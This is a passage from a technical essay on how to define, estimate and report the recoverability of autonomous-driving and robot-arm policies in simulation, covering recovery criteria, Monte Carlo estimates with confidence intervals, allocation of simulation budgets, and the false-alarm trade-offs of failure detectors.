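The evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Tandon and colleagues describe their list as a small sample and note that there is no central reporting system. They have no count of the stops that caused no trouble or prevented a crash. Some of the incidents aren't really about stopping, such as one in which a car drove at night without headlights.

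The vehicles were arguably right to stop and merely chose bad places, so a recovery test has to look at where the car stops. A car across a fire station exit is as stationary as one on a hard shoulder, but it is in the way. The Austin weather case also shows that requiring the car to pull over is not enough.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) gives successful and failed manoeuvres separate end states. After a successful manoeuvre, the vehicle returns to normal driving. After a failed one, it enters a post-incident state, in which it might switch on its hazard lights and alert the emergency services. Recovery tests could likewise treat safe stops as a separate outcome, and report the numbers of resumed drives, safe stops and crashes. If a policy resumes driving in 60 of 100 attempts, stops safely in 30 and crashes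 in 10, a single recovery rate would be either 60% or 90%, depending on whether the safe stops count as recoveries.

Arab and colleagues also distinguish reversible losses, such as a minor traffic violation, from irreversible ones, such as an injury. This distinction could determine which violations end an attempt in a recovery test and which are only recorded. Collisions also differ in severity, but a pass-or-fail score counts them all equally. In 1,880 simulations of a truck blocking a T-junction, steering manoeuvres avoided the collision in 81% of cases and cut the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. An impact at the lower speed has less than a quarter of the energy.

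### What a report has to state

Testers don't all need to use the same criterion, since a skid and a blocked junction call for different ones. But nobody can compare two recovery rates without knowing:

- the start states, and what was controlling the vehicle during the attempt
- every limit on the end state, with units, and how long the vehicle had to stay within them
- the time allowed, in seconds, and how the tester scored attempts that ran out of time
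- which violations ended an attempt
- whether a stop counted as a success, and if so, where the vehicle was allowed to stop
- how long the run continued after the recovery, and what was driving by then

Publishing the full trajectories would be better still, because other researchers could then score the same runs under their own criteria. The runs would have to continue past the moment of success, however. Ilie and colleagues' simulated attempts stop there, so even complete recordings would not show how many of the transferred policy's 109 recoveries would have passed Kieto's one-second test.

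## Estimating recoverability from simulated attempts

Once a tester has decided what counts as recovered, each simulated attempt either succeeds or fails. A single attempt is weak evidence if chance affects the outcome. The same policy might recover from the same skid on one run and hit a van on the next because the van's driver reacted differently. Testers therefore repeat the attempt and estimate a probability:

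R(s) = the probability that the policy, starting from state s, reaches the recovered region in the time allowed without a violation on the way

The procedure is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means that random trials take the place of an exact calculation:

1. Bring the simulator to the disturbed state s and save everything in it.
2. Restore s and check that it matches the saved copy.
3. Run the controller until it recovers, commits a violation or runs out of time. Draw fresh random numbers for every source of randomness that the test is supposed to cover.
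4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B attempts, and count the successes, k.
5. Report R̂(s) = k/B with a confidence interval, and state what varied between attempts.

The saved copy needs more than positions and speeds. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method that branches from saved simulator states, the copy also includes the elapsed time and the state of the random-number generator. A restored run then has the same random events as the original, and only the policy's actions are new. That suits the method's purpose, but a tester who wants traffic to vary across the B attempts has to reseed the generator after each restore.

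*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robot arms, checked whether saved states were restored correctly by replaying them and comparing the arm's movements with the recording. All 3,000 replays matched exactly, but a stricter test without added noise found an error in what the policy observed on tasks with simulated sensor noise, and the researchers had to repeat the affected attempts. If a driving policy has a memory, the saved state must include it.

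### What varies between attempts

If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, all B attempts are identical and k/B can only be 0 or 1. Something has to vary between attempts to give a probability between 0 and 1, and the meaning of that probability depends on what varies.

| What varies | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|
| Other road users' behaviour | How often the policy recovers across that range of traffic |
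| Tyre grip or vehicle mass | How much recovery depends on conditions the tester doesn't know exactly |
| The policy's own random choices | How consistently it recovers from one fixed situation |
| Noise added to its commands | How well it tolerates small errors in steering and braking |

Suppose a policy recovers from a given skid whenever the friction coefficient is above 0.55. If the tester draws friction evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate will be about 75%. But on any particular road the outcome is certain, so the 75% describes the tester's uncertainty about the road. Ilie and colleagues kept tyre grip fixed in their simulated skid test to make the scores comparable, so their recovery rates leave out this uncertainty.

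The simulator can also add unintended variation. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated identical runs in CARLA and found that road users strayed up to 59 cm from their average paths. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer's load was at most 75% and the run ended at the first collision. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year* (2020) announced a setting that makes background traffic repeat exactly, as long as the simulator and the traffic software run in sync.

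More recent tests still find differences between repeated runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, from five runs of one CARLA scenario with the same random seed. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics diverged. Most recovery tests would already have recorded a failure at the collision, but the divergence matters more in tests like that of Fatima and colleagues, where a recovery attempt can begin with one. A study by Osikowicz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA may give inconsistent results.

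### Four attempts per state on a robot arm

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used this estimator in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* to find when a failing run can no longer be saved. They studied a simulated robot arm, rather than driving, on jobs such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The policy that controls the arm is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

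In the original 500 runs, the policy always chose its most probable action. It finished the task in 51.6% of them and ran out of time at 520 steps in the rest. Rogers and colleagues then took 51 of the failures, restored the simulator at 838 points along them, which they call probes, and ran four continuations from each. Always choosing the most probable action would have reproduced the recorded failure, so in the continuations the policy picked its actions at random, according to the probabilities it assigned them.

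Randomising the policy's actions makes it a slightly different policy. In one run, the original policy got stuck against the roof of a microwave at about step 207, while the randomised one occasionally got free. When carrying objects, the randomised policy dropped them more often. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low for the original policy. A driving policy that samples its actions in the test but not on the road would have the same problem.

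Rogers and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest probe after which every probe has an estimated chance of success of 0.1 or less:

t* = the earliest probe such that R̂(s_t) ≤ 0.1 at every later probe t

With four attempts, R̂ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so "0.1 or less" means no successes. With 20 attempts, the same rule allows up to two. The point of no return therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

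The estimated point of no return also depends on luck. Suppose the true chance of recovery is only 2% at each of a run's last ten probes. Over their 40 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%. One success moves the estimate later, even though the true chance was below the threshold at all ten probes. The estimate can also be too early. If the true chance is 20% at each of the last two probes, all eight attempts still fail 17% of the time.

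A further problem is that each continuation had only the time left in the original run. With fewer than 100 steps remaining, 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18–23% when 200 steps remained. Rogers and colleagues therefore left out points of no return after step 420 when they tested early warnings. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave each attempt a fresh time allowance in a side experiment, 29 of 55 failures changed label. A driving test should normally give each attempt a fresh allowance too, because the scheduled end of the test doesn't affect whether a skidding car can recover, and real deadlines, such as an approaching van, are already part of the state.

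The chance of recovery can rise again after falling, although "point of no return" also suggests that it can't. A car sliding past a parked lorry may have no safe way to steer while it is alongside, then have one a second later if it gets past. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues allow for this by looking for the latest saved state with an adequate chance of success, regardless of the chance at earlier states. They compared letting the policy carry on alone with first using a scripted manoeuvre to back the arm away. They tested 20 failures with 32 attempts per state, and in 8 of them the chance of success with the manoeuvre rose and fell by more than luck would explain. They found no such case with the policy alone.

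### What a few attempts can show

Simulating four attempts takes little compute but often misses a real chance of recovery. If the true chance is 30%, all four attempts fail with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%, and the state would look unrecoverable.

The textbook confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1−p̂)/B) with p̂ = k/B, makes this worse. After four failures it runs from 0 to 0, as if the tester were certain. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommend the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well even with three attempts:

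[p̂ + z²/(2B) ± z·√(p̂(1−p̂)/B + z²/(4B²))] / (1 + z²/B), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

| Attempts | Interval if none succeed | Interval if a quarter succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–49% | 5–70% |
| 16 | 0–19% | 10–49% |
| 32 | 0–11% | 13–42% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 18–34% |

A tester needs 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance of recovery is below 10%, because 0.9²⁸ is just over 0.05 and 0.9²⁹ is just under it. The table is slightly stricter because its intervals are two-sided. Four failures are too few to call a state unrecoverable at a threshold of 10%, though a run of neighbouring states without a success is better evidence.

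High success rates are uncertain too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%. This is the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider than Wilson's but guarantees at least the stated confidence for any number of attempts. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires start states and noise to be drawn independently. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

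A lucky success also becomes more likely when a tester counts any success among several attempts. If eight controllers each independently have a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 57% of the time. This affects rules like XMind's, which count an action as recoverable in a given traffic condition if at least one rollout is collision-free. In a deterministic simulator, one success shows that some control could save the car, but not that the policy would find it again.

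D'Oro and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a script that replays an AI model's recorded clicks regardless of what is on the screen. On a benchmark where each task always starts the same way, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. When the starting conditions varied, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%.

Searching a long run for one promising state has the same effect. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues rechecked failures that each had 28 saved states. They call a state recoverable if a deliberately cautious estimate of its chance of success is at least 50%, which in practice requires at least three successes in four attempts. A state with a true chance of 30% meets that threshold only 8% of the time, but if all 28 states had that chance, at least one would meet it in about 91% of failures.

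The remedy is to run more attempts from the doubtful states. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues raise the number to 16 for states near the threshold, and require ten successes out of the 16 to pass. With 16 attempts from each of the 28 states, the 91% in this example drops to about 18%. Their recheck with 32 attempts per state reversed fewer than 2% of the labels and never changed whether a failure contained a recoverable state.

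A tester can also decline to label a state when the evidence is weak. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restored 200 states in which a language model had made an error on a mathematics problem, and compared continuing from the error with undoing it. They labelled 101 of these states "ambiguous", which is probably more honest than forcing each into a yes or no.

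### Choosing the start states

A recovery rate is an average over start states, so it depends on how the tester chose them.

**A grid** covers chosen values evenly, as in Kieto's proposed 30 offsets or the 294 skids that Ilie and colleagues tested. It is good for finding where recovery fails. Its average result does not represent recoverability on real roads, because a car 3 m out of its lane counts as much as one 1 m out, although small deviations are presumably far more common.

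Grids also make small numbers of attempts more useful. Bulat and colleagues tested whether policies could drive between two parked cars, at 12 gap widths from 3.64 m down to nothing, with three runs at each width. This isn't a recovery test, but the same analysis would work for one. Three failures at a single width leave the true success rate anywhere up to 56%. Bulat and colleagues instead fit one curve through the runs at all widths:

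P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the width, β sets how steeply the success rate rises, and x* is the width at which the success rate reaches 50%. For a policy called TFv6, the estimated x* is 2.84 m, with an interval from 2.59 m to 3.14 m. The curve combines evidence from neighbouring widths, but using it means assuming that success rises steadily as the gap widens.

Start states that a tester constructs also need checking in the simulator. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects for another scenario. Seven passed every geometry check but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road once the physics ran.

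When disturbances are random, the measured recovery rate can depend heavily on the distribution they are drawn from. For training, Ilie and colleagues drew speeds uniformly from 2 to 12 m/s and heading errors uniformly up to 45° either way, which gives the policy broad practice but does not represent how real cars skid. If a policy recovers from 95% of mild skids and 20% of severe ones, its recovery rate is 57.5% when the two are equally common and 87.5% when nine out of ten are mild.

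**States from the policy's own failures** are ones it actually reaches. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 629 failures of a single robot-arm policy and kept 384 for testing. It was often unclear when a failure began, so an annotator marked an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, and each test started from its midpoint. Every policy tested started from the same restored states.

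Li and colleagues' results show that testing a policy only from failure states can miss a drop in its success when it starts tasks from the beginning. They retrained the policy on recordings of people rescuing the arm. On 240 of the test failures, the retrained policy's recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a version with the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But when it started tasks from the beginning, its success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original policy's.

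Restarting only from failures also leaves out the dangers that the policy escaped. If a policy enters 1,000 dangerous states and recovers from 990, the tester has only ten failures to restart from, and they are the policy's hardest or unluckiest cases. To estimate the share of dangerous states the policy recovers from, the tester has to save states when the danger arises, before the outcome is known. The tester could, for instance, save the state whenever the predicted time to a collision drops below two seconds.

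### Spending a fixed budget

Computing time is limited, so more attempts per state mean fewer states. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), which deals with repeated answers from language models, gives a formula that applies equally well here. With Q start states and n attempts at each, the variance of the average recovery rate is

Var = (σ_B² + σ_W²/n) / Q

where σ_B² is the variance of the true chances between states and σ_W² is the average variance of a single attempt within a state. Suppose the policy has a 90% chance of recovering from half the states and a 10% chance from the other half. Then σ_B² = 0.16 and σ_W² = 0.09, and a budget of 1,200 attempts gives these results:

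| States | Attempts per state | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 300 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 30 | 6.4 points |

One attempt per state is best for estimating average recoverability, because further attempts from the same state add little to what the tester has already learned.

A tester who treated all 1,200 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 1.4 points in every row, which in the last row is less than a quarter of the true figure. D'Oro and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, first the larger groups and then the attempts within them. Start states can also form groups that need similar treatment, such as fifty skids on the same bend. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues accounted for their task variants coming from only ten basic tasks, one of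 their intervals more than doubled in width.

One attempt per state stops being the best choice if the states are expensive to obtain. If preparing a state costs c_p and each attempt costs c_r, the best number of attempts is

n* = √((c_p/c_r) · (σ_W²/σ_B²))

If finding and saving a state takes as much computing as 16 attempts, the example gives n* = √(16 × 0.5625) = 3.

One attempt per state is not enough when the tester wants to label each state, for example to locate a point of no return or to train a network that predicts recoverability. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two ways of using 128 answers per problem to label problems that a language model almost never solves. A single estimate from all 128 answers gave more reproducible labels than splitting them into four groups of 32 and labeling a problem only if all four estimates agreed.

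A tester can also allocate attempts in stages. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes running a few attempts at every state and then using the results to decide where to spend the rest. For estimating an average, the ideal number of attempts at a state is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is its chance of success. A state with a 50% chance should get about 3.6 times as many attempts as one with a 2% chance. For labeling states as recoverable or not, the extra attempts should go to states near the threshold. If the point of no return is set at 10%, those are the states that seem to have about a 10% chance. If the tester also reports an average, each state must keep the same weight in it however many attempts it received, or the doubtful states will dominate the result.

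## Telling recoverable states from the rest

The formula for stopping distance gives the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states for a car braking towards a stationary load. No such formula exists for a neural network driving in traffic, because the outcome depends on how the network responds to every new observation and on what other drivers do. Testers have to locate the boundary by simulation, by optimisation, or by training a second network to predict it. All three methods misclassify some states, especially close to the boundary.

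### Why the boundary is blurred

Nearby states can have opposite outcomes. For example, a policy might approach a post in the middle of the road. If the post is clearly to one side of the car's path, the policy passes on the other side, but if the post is almost dead centre, the policy may waver between left and right and hit it. The failures then form a strip a few centimetres wide between two regions of success, and a grid of start states 50 cm apart could miss it. Ahmed and Begum (2026) note in *TAIL-Safe* that even deterministic policies can behave unpredictably after minor changes in the starting conditions.

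Whether a state is recoverable can also depend on facts the car's sensors can't detect. A car 35 m from the load at 20 m/s can stop if the road allows braking at 8 m/s², but not if it allows only 4 m/s². If the two roads look the same to the sensors, no detector that relies on them can be right about both. If 30% of such roads are slippery, the detector can at best report a 70% chance of recovery. The same problem arises when a driver waiting at a side road may or may not pull out.

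Repeated attempts reduce only part of this uncertainty. After 5,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, a tester knows the recovery rate almost exactly but still can't predict whether the next one will succeed. The hardest skid that Ilie and colleagues tried on their physical car may be such a state, since the car recovered in half of the runs.

Measuring a hidden fact such as tire grip can help identify recoverable states when running more attempts can't. For example, a 50% recovery rate might combine dry roads, where the car always recovers, with wet roads, where it never does.

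### Finding the moment when a crash became unavoidable

A recording of a crash shows what the other drivers did, which removes one of the unknowns. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) used this in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* to check whether warning metrics give warnings in time. For each moment of a trip, they asked whether the tested car could still have avoided a collision over the next 2 s if every other vehicle had moved exactly as recorded.

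They wrote this as an optimisation problem with nothing to optimise. A solver looks for any sequence of 20 accelerations, one for each 0.1 s, that meets three conditions:

- The car's motion follows from a simplified model of its dynamics, s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·u(t), where u is the acceleration forwards and sideways.
- Braking and steering together stay within the grip of the tyres.
- The car never overlaps another vehicle. Three circles of radius 1.3 m stand in for each vehicle, so circles on different vehicles must keep their centres at least 2.6 m apart.

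If no sequence exists, the collision is unavoidable from that moment. This is stronger evidence than a failed search through a small library of manoeuvres, because it rules out every control sequence that the model allows. But the model makes errors in both directions. The circles are wider than the 2 m cars, so the solver rejects some narrow escapes. It can also accept escapes that would fail, because a car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 s to stop, which is longer than the horizon, and the basic formulation doesn't require the car to stay on the road.

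Yan and colleagues compared three metrics that differ mainly in their assumptions about the next few seconds. The main dataset contained 5,050 simulated trips of 400 m on a straight three-lane motorway, 50 of which ended in a crash. They also applied the metrics to one real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

| Metric | Other vehicles | Tested car | Warning before the roundabout crash became unavoidable |
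|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | keep their speed and heading | keeps its speed and heading | none |
| PEGASUS Criticality Metric | keep their speed and heading | makes the best evasive manoeuvre | 0.5 s |
| MPrISM | one makes the most dangerous move it can | makes the best evasive manoeuvre | 0.7 s |

On the simulated trips, MPrISM had the highest recall, meaning it caught the largest share of the dangerous moments. The PEGASUS metric generally had better precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Time to collision did worst overall, partly because it covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Recall generally fell when the alarm had to come 0.5 s or 1 s before a collision became unavoidable, which is when an alarm would be most useful.

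Many of the errors came from wrong assumptions about other drivers. MPrISM raised a false alarm when the tested car overtook another, because it assumed the other car would swerve into the tested car. The PEGASUS metric missed the danger when a car cut in sharply, because it assumed that car would hold its course.

Yan and colleagues count any alarm on a crash-free trip as false, so a metric is penalized for correctly detecting a dangerous cut-in if the policy then brakes in time. They left out near misses because they saw no objective way to define them. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes the same difficulty, in that researchers have not agreed on a time to collision that marks danger, and many encounters with values below 1.5 s end safely.

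Several later studies use simpler rules. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), which inserts objects into the path of recorded drives, treats a collision as unavoidable if constant braking at up to 8 m/s² cannot prevent it. Such cases occurred only at the shortest look-ahead time, 0.5 s, where they made up 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other. Because the rule considers only braking, these figures may include some collisions that a swerve could have avoided.

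*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly beforehand, the car had 5 m of space to the side or more than v²/(2a) + 1.5 m ahead, with a = 6.5 m/s². By this rule, 40% of collisions were avoidable when one of CARLA's built-in controllers was driving, and 84% when a learned policy was driving in the same set-up. The rule is lenient, since a car may have enough space at a moment when there is no reason to brake or swerve.

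A policy can also fail well short of the physical limit. In one set of runs from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the tested vehicle avoided a collision in every run that required braking at 5.30 m/s² or less. It crashed in all six runs that required between 5.56 and 6.07 m/s², so the policy's boundary lay somewhere between 5.30 and 5.56 m/s². The car's assumed maximum was 7.06 m/s², so braking could have prevented all six crashes, but the vehicle did not brake in any of them.

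### Why a label needs a named intervention

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how far the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states moves when the intervention changes. They took 66 failures of one robot-arm policy and restored the simulator at every saved checkpoint. From each checkpoint, they tried both letting the policy continue and running a fixed script before returning control to the policy. The script freezes the arm for a moment, lowers and opens the gripper if the last command was to close it, and pulls the arm back. It takes 20 or 30 of the 220 steps allowed for the task.

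For a set of interventions A, the value of a state is the best chance of success that any of them offers:

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) for any intervention a in A

With the threshold for V(s) at 50%, only 14 of the 66 failures contained a recoverable checkpoint when the policy continued, compared with 33 with the script. Counting checkpoints that were recoverable under either intervention raised the total to 34 failures, leaving 32 with none.

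The script also changed how late a rescue could begin. The median last recoverable checkpoint was step 44 when the policy continued and step 64 with the script. Of the 13 failures that were recoverable both ways, the last recoverable checkpoint was later with the script in 11 and earlier in 2.

The same recorded state can be recoverable under one intervention but not another, so a label is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) instead calls a failure state recoverable if some recovery policy exists that would complete the task. A tester could never rule out the existence of such a policy by trying policies one at a time.

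Adding an intervention can also make things worse if the system uses it at the wrong time. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions, the script reduced the number of failures with a recoverable checkpoint from 50 to 43 out of 51. With more noise, the script reduced the number from 51 to 41 out of 87. V(s) doesn't reflect this harm because it is calculated from whichever intervention works better, whereas a robot or a car has to choose before it sees the outcome.

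### Learning the region where a policy succeeds

Restarting the simulator gives results only for the states that somebody has tried. Ahmed and Begum trained a network to cover the states in between. Their robot arm picks up a sweet in one task and places it in a bowl in another. The arm learned each task from 45 demonstrations and often failed when the researchers moved the objects by up to 5 cm or turned them by up to 30°.

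Their method first computes a momentary score, h. This combines how well the camera can see the object, how closely the view resembles the training images, and how good a grasp the gripper could make. A small network adjusts the weights during the task, because the gripper inevitably blocks the view as it closes. Since the arm can be in a good position now and still fail later, a second score looks ahead to the worst moment:

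Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ·Q(s′, π(s′))}

Here s′ is the next state and γ = 0.99. Like Guan and Li's procedure for the feasible set, the calculation uses the policy's own next action. A negative Q predicts failure. When the policy proposes an action with a negative Q, the system adjusts the action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps.

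Training Q required examples of failure, so Ahmed and Begum built a simulated copy of the workspace from 100 photographs. They ran the policy there about 500 times per task with various disturbances, and about 40% of the runs failed.

They also forced the network to be smooth. For any two state-action pairs x and y,

|Q(x) − Q(y)| ≤ 2.5 · (distance between x and y)

If Q is 0.5 at one pair, it cannot fall below zero anywhere within a distance of 0.2. The argument for this limit is that a small movement of the gripper changes the view and the possible grasp only slightly, so a state between two safe ones is probably safe too. But the limit constrains only the network, so where a tiny change decides whether a grasp holds or slips, the smooth score has to be wrong on one side of the boundary. In 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot, the simulated copy had predicted success, and Ahmed and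 Begum suspect that their safe region is slightly too large near contact.

Even so, the success rate rose from 20–25% to 100% on both tasks, with 200 simulated and 50 real runs in each condition. Some of the lower figures must be approximate, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5. On test data, the network misclassified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. These results hold only for disturbances like those in training. The predictions become unreliable when an object moves more than 5 cm or turns more than 30°.

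A comparison with other detectors shows that spotting a bad state is easier than finding a way out of it. One alternative flagged a state when five separately trained copies of the policy disagreed. It did barely better than chance because the copies tended to produce the same wrong action. Another was a network trained only to classify states as safe or unsafe. It detected unsafe states almost as well as Q did, but its output was nearly flat across the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of which way to move. Only 6.9% of its corrections succeeded, but success was defined as Ahmed and Begum's own Q function becoming positive, which favours their method.

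### Yes, no or uncertain

Q ranks states well, but its scores are not probabilities. Read as probabilities, they would be off by 37 percentage points on average, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of success. A car's designer might need to know the actual chance of success to decide whether a takeover is worth its risks.

Suppose a tester calls a state recoverable when its chance of recovery is at least 50%, and uses "uncertain" when the 95% interval includes 50%. Three states could then get these labels:

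| Successes | Yes or no | Probability | With a third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | recoverable | 50% (15–85%) | uncertain |
| 50 of 100 | recoverable | 50% (40–60%) | uncertain |
| 95 of 100 | recoverable | 95% (89–98%) | recoverable |

The yes-or-no label treats all three states alike. The third class separates the last state from the others, but it groups a state that needs more attempts with one whose chance of recovery really is close to 50%. The probability and its interval keep this information, and a tester can derive either kind of label from them later.

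The exact rule for the third class also matters. Jiang and colleagues, who studied errors by a language model, call a state recoverable if continuing succeeds at least half the time. They call it irreversible but avoidable if continuing succeeds at most a quarter of the time and undoing the error succeeds at least half the time. They call every other state ambiguous, even one where many attempts confirm that neither continuing nor undoing the error ever succeeds. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) has a narrower class, "unknown", for robot recordings that don't show whether the robot recovered, and leaves them out when training its model to predict recovery.

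Another option is a graded danger score, though it doesn't measure recoverability. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores completed drives by how close the car came to an unsafe interaction and for how long. This separates a comfortable pass from a near miss, which a collision label cannot do. But a car that gets into trouble and recovers skilfully scores worse than one that was never in danger.

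### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if unrecoverable states are rare. Suppose the policy cannot recover by itself from 1% of states, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of state. Out of 10,000 states:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Recoverable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

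Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. Ahmed and Begum's error rates are much lower, and 99% of the alarms on their test data were correct, but about 70% of the states in that data were unsafe. If only 1% of states were unsafe, the same error rates would make about 39% of alarms correct.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, a monitor that predicts whether a driving policy's planned path will bring the car within 1 m of another road user. By that standard, 8% of the plans on ordinary recorded drives were bad, compared with 50% of those in a simulator for dangerous scenes. With the alarm set to catch half of the bad plans, 63% of alarms were correct on the recorded drives and 95% in the simulator. But the monitor was hardly any better in the simulator. The published figures imply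 that it raised a false alarm on 2.6% of good plans on the recorded drives and 2.7% in the simulator.

Those percentages count each moment separately, but passengers experience a run of consecutive alarms as one event. When Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive moments into episodes, the alarms caught only 34–54% of the dangerous ones, depending on the policy, at a rate of one false alarm every two minutes. Catching 71–84% meant a false alarm every 30 seconds, and a car that braked hard each time would be unusable.

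Whether false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. If the detector misses a state from which the policy will crash, the policy stays in control and crashes. If it raises a false alarm, the car may brake or hand over control for no reason, which on a busy motorway could itself cause a collision. Let p be the chance that the policy will fail, C_m the cost of a missed failure and C_f the cost of a false alarm. If the intervention reliably prevents the failure, acting is worthwhile when

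p · C_m > (1 − p) · C_f

If a missed failure is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the probability of failure, p, exceeds about 1%, so an alarm that is right 16% of the time is well worth acting on. The ratio might be that high when the response is to ease off the accelerator. If the alarm triggers emergency braking in dense traffic and the ratio is only three to one, p has to exceed 25%, and acting on the same alarm does more harm than good.

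Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh the benefit of catching failures. In their model, each alarm stops the robot, resets the task and starts a new attempt. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it at the first step saves only the time it would have wasted, equal to about 0.23 resets. Stopping a good attempt wastes the equivalent of about 1.2 resets. About 14% of attempts failed, so a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would still lose more than it saved if it also stopped more than about 3% of the good attempts. A real monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, stopped 7.25% of them. Because it also missed some failures and caught others late, it could have stopped only 1% of the good attempts and still broken even.

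Worst-case methods tend to raise many false alarms. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on driving plans made without knowledge of a nearby vehicle. Reachability methods caught 92–99% of the most dangerous plans, but only 23–35% of their alarms were correct. A trained network caught 92%, and 72% of its alarms were correct. But the network had an advantage because the labels came from the same rule-based score that it had learned to predict.

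When a tester uses the labels to choose start states, wrongly discarding a recoverable state hides a failure that a better policy would have avoided. The opposite error, keeping an impossible state, lowers every policy's recovery rate by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ranking.

### Why a failed rescue proves little

A state may be recoverable even if a rescue from it failed, because the rescue may have started too late, used the wrong manoeuvre or been unlucky. Xiong and colleagues tested two versions of their monitor with the same braking system in the same simulated scenes. When another vehicle approached head-on, the car collided in 55.6% of runs using the first version and 43.6% using the second. So at least 12% of the runs using the first version ended in a collision that the same brakes could have prevented with a different alarm.

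A different control might have prevented some of the 127 scenarios that Guan and Li's correction left unsafe, or some of the 32 robot failures that neither of the two interventions could save. Showing that a state is unrecoverable requires an argument that covers every possible control, such as a solver's proof that no escape exists in its model.

If designers train a detector on failed rescues and label all of those states unrecoverable, it may learn to apply that label even where a better manoeuvre would save the car. If the car then attempts a rescue only where the detector predicts success, it will collect no evidence to correct the error. Simulation makes that evidence easier to collect, because testers can keep trying new manoeuvres from the states that the detector labels unrecoverable.

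## What the scores show when models are compared

Recovery rates can support a ranking if the controllers all attempt the same start states in the same vehicle, with the same recovery criterion and time limit. The controller with the highest rate recovered from the most start states, though another might rank first on a different set of states.

The policies being compared must also use the same software to turn their plans into movement. In *Lao Siji*'s tests of ordinary driving, its system scored 0.907 on 433 simulated scenes, while a policy called garage scored 0.774. But *Lao Siji* passes its policy's plans through extra software that sets the car's speed and keeps it from hitting the vehicle ahead. This software accounted for most of the gap. When the simulator received both policies' plans directly, the scores were 0.785 and 0.774, a difference that could easily be chance.

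### Equal totals, different skids

In the skid test by Ilie and colleagues, the racing-only policy recovered from 95 of the 294 start states and the recovery-only policy from 94. Judging by these totals, the choice between them seems to matter little.

The maps that Ilie and colleagues published alongside the totals suggest otherwise. Each map is a 7 × 7 grid, with sideslip on the horizontal axis and yaw rate on the vertical axis. Each cell covers six runs, one for each combination of speed and heading error, and its colour shows the share that recovered. Each quadrant contains nine cells, or 54 runs. The other 78 runs lie on the middle row and column, where the car starts with zero yaw rate or zero sideslip.

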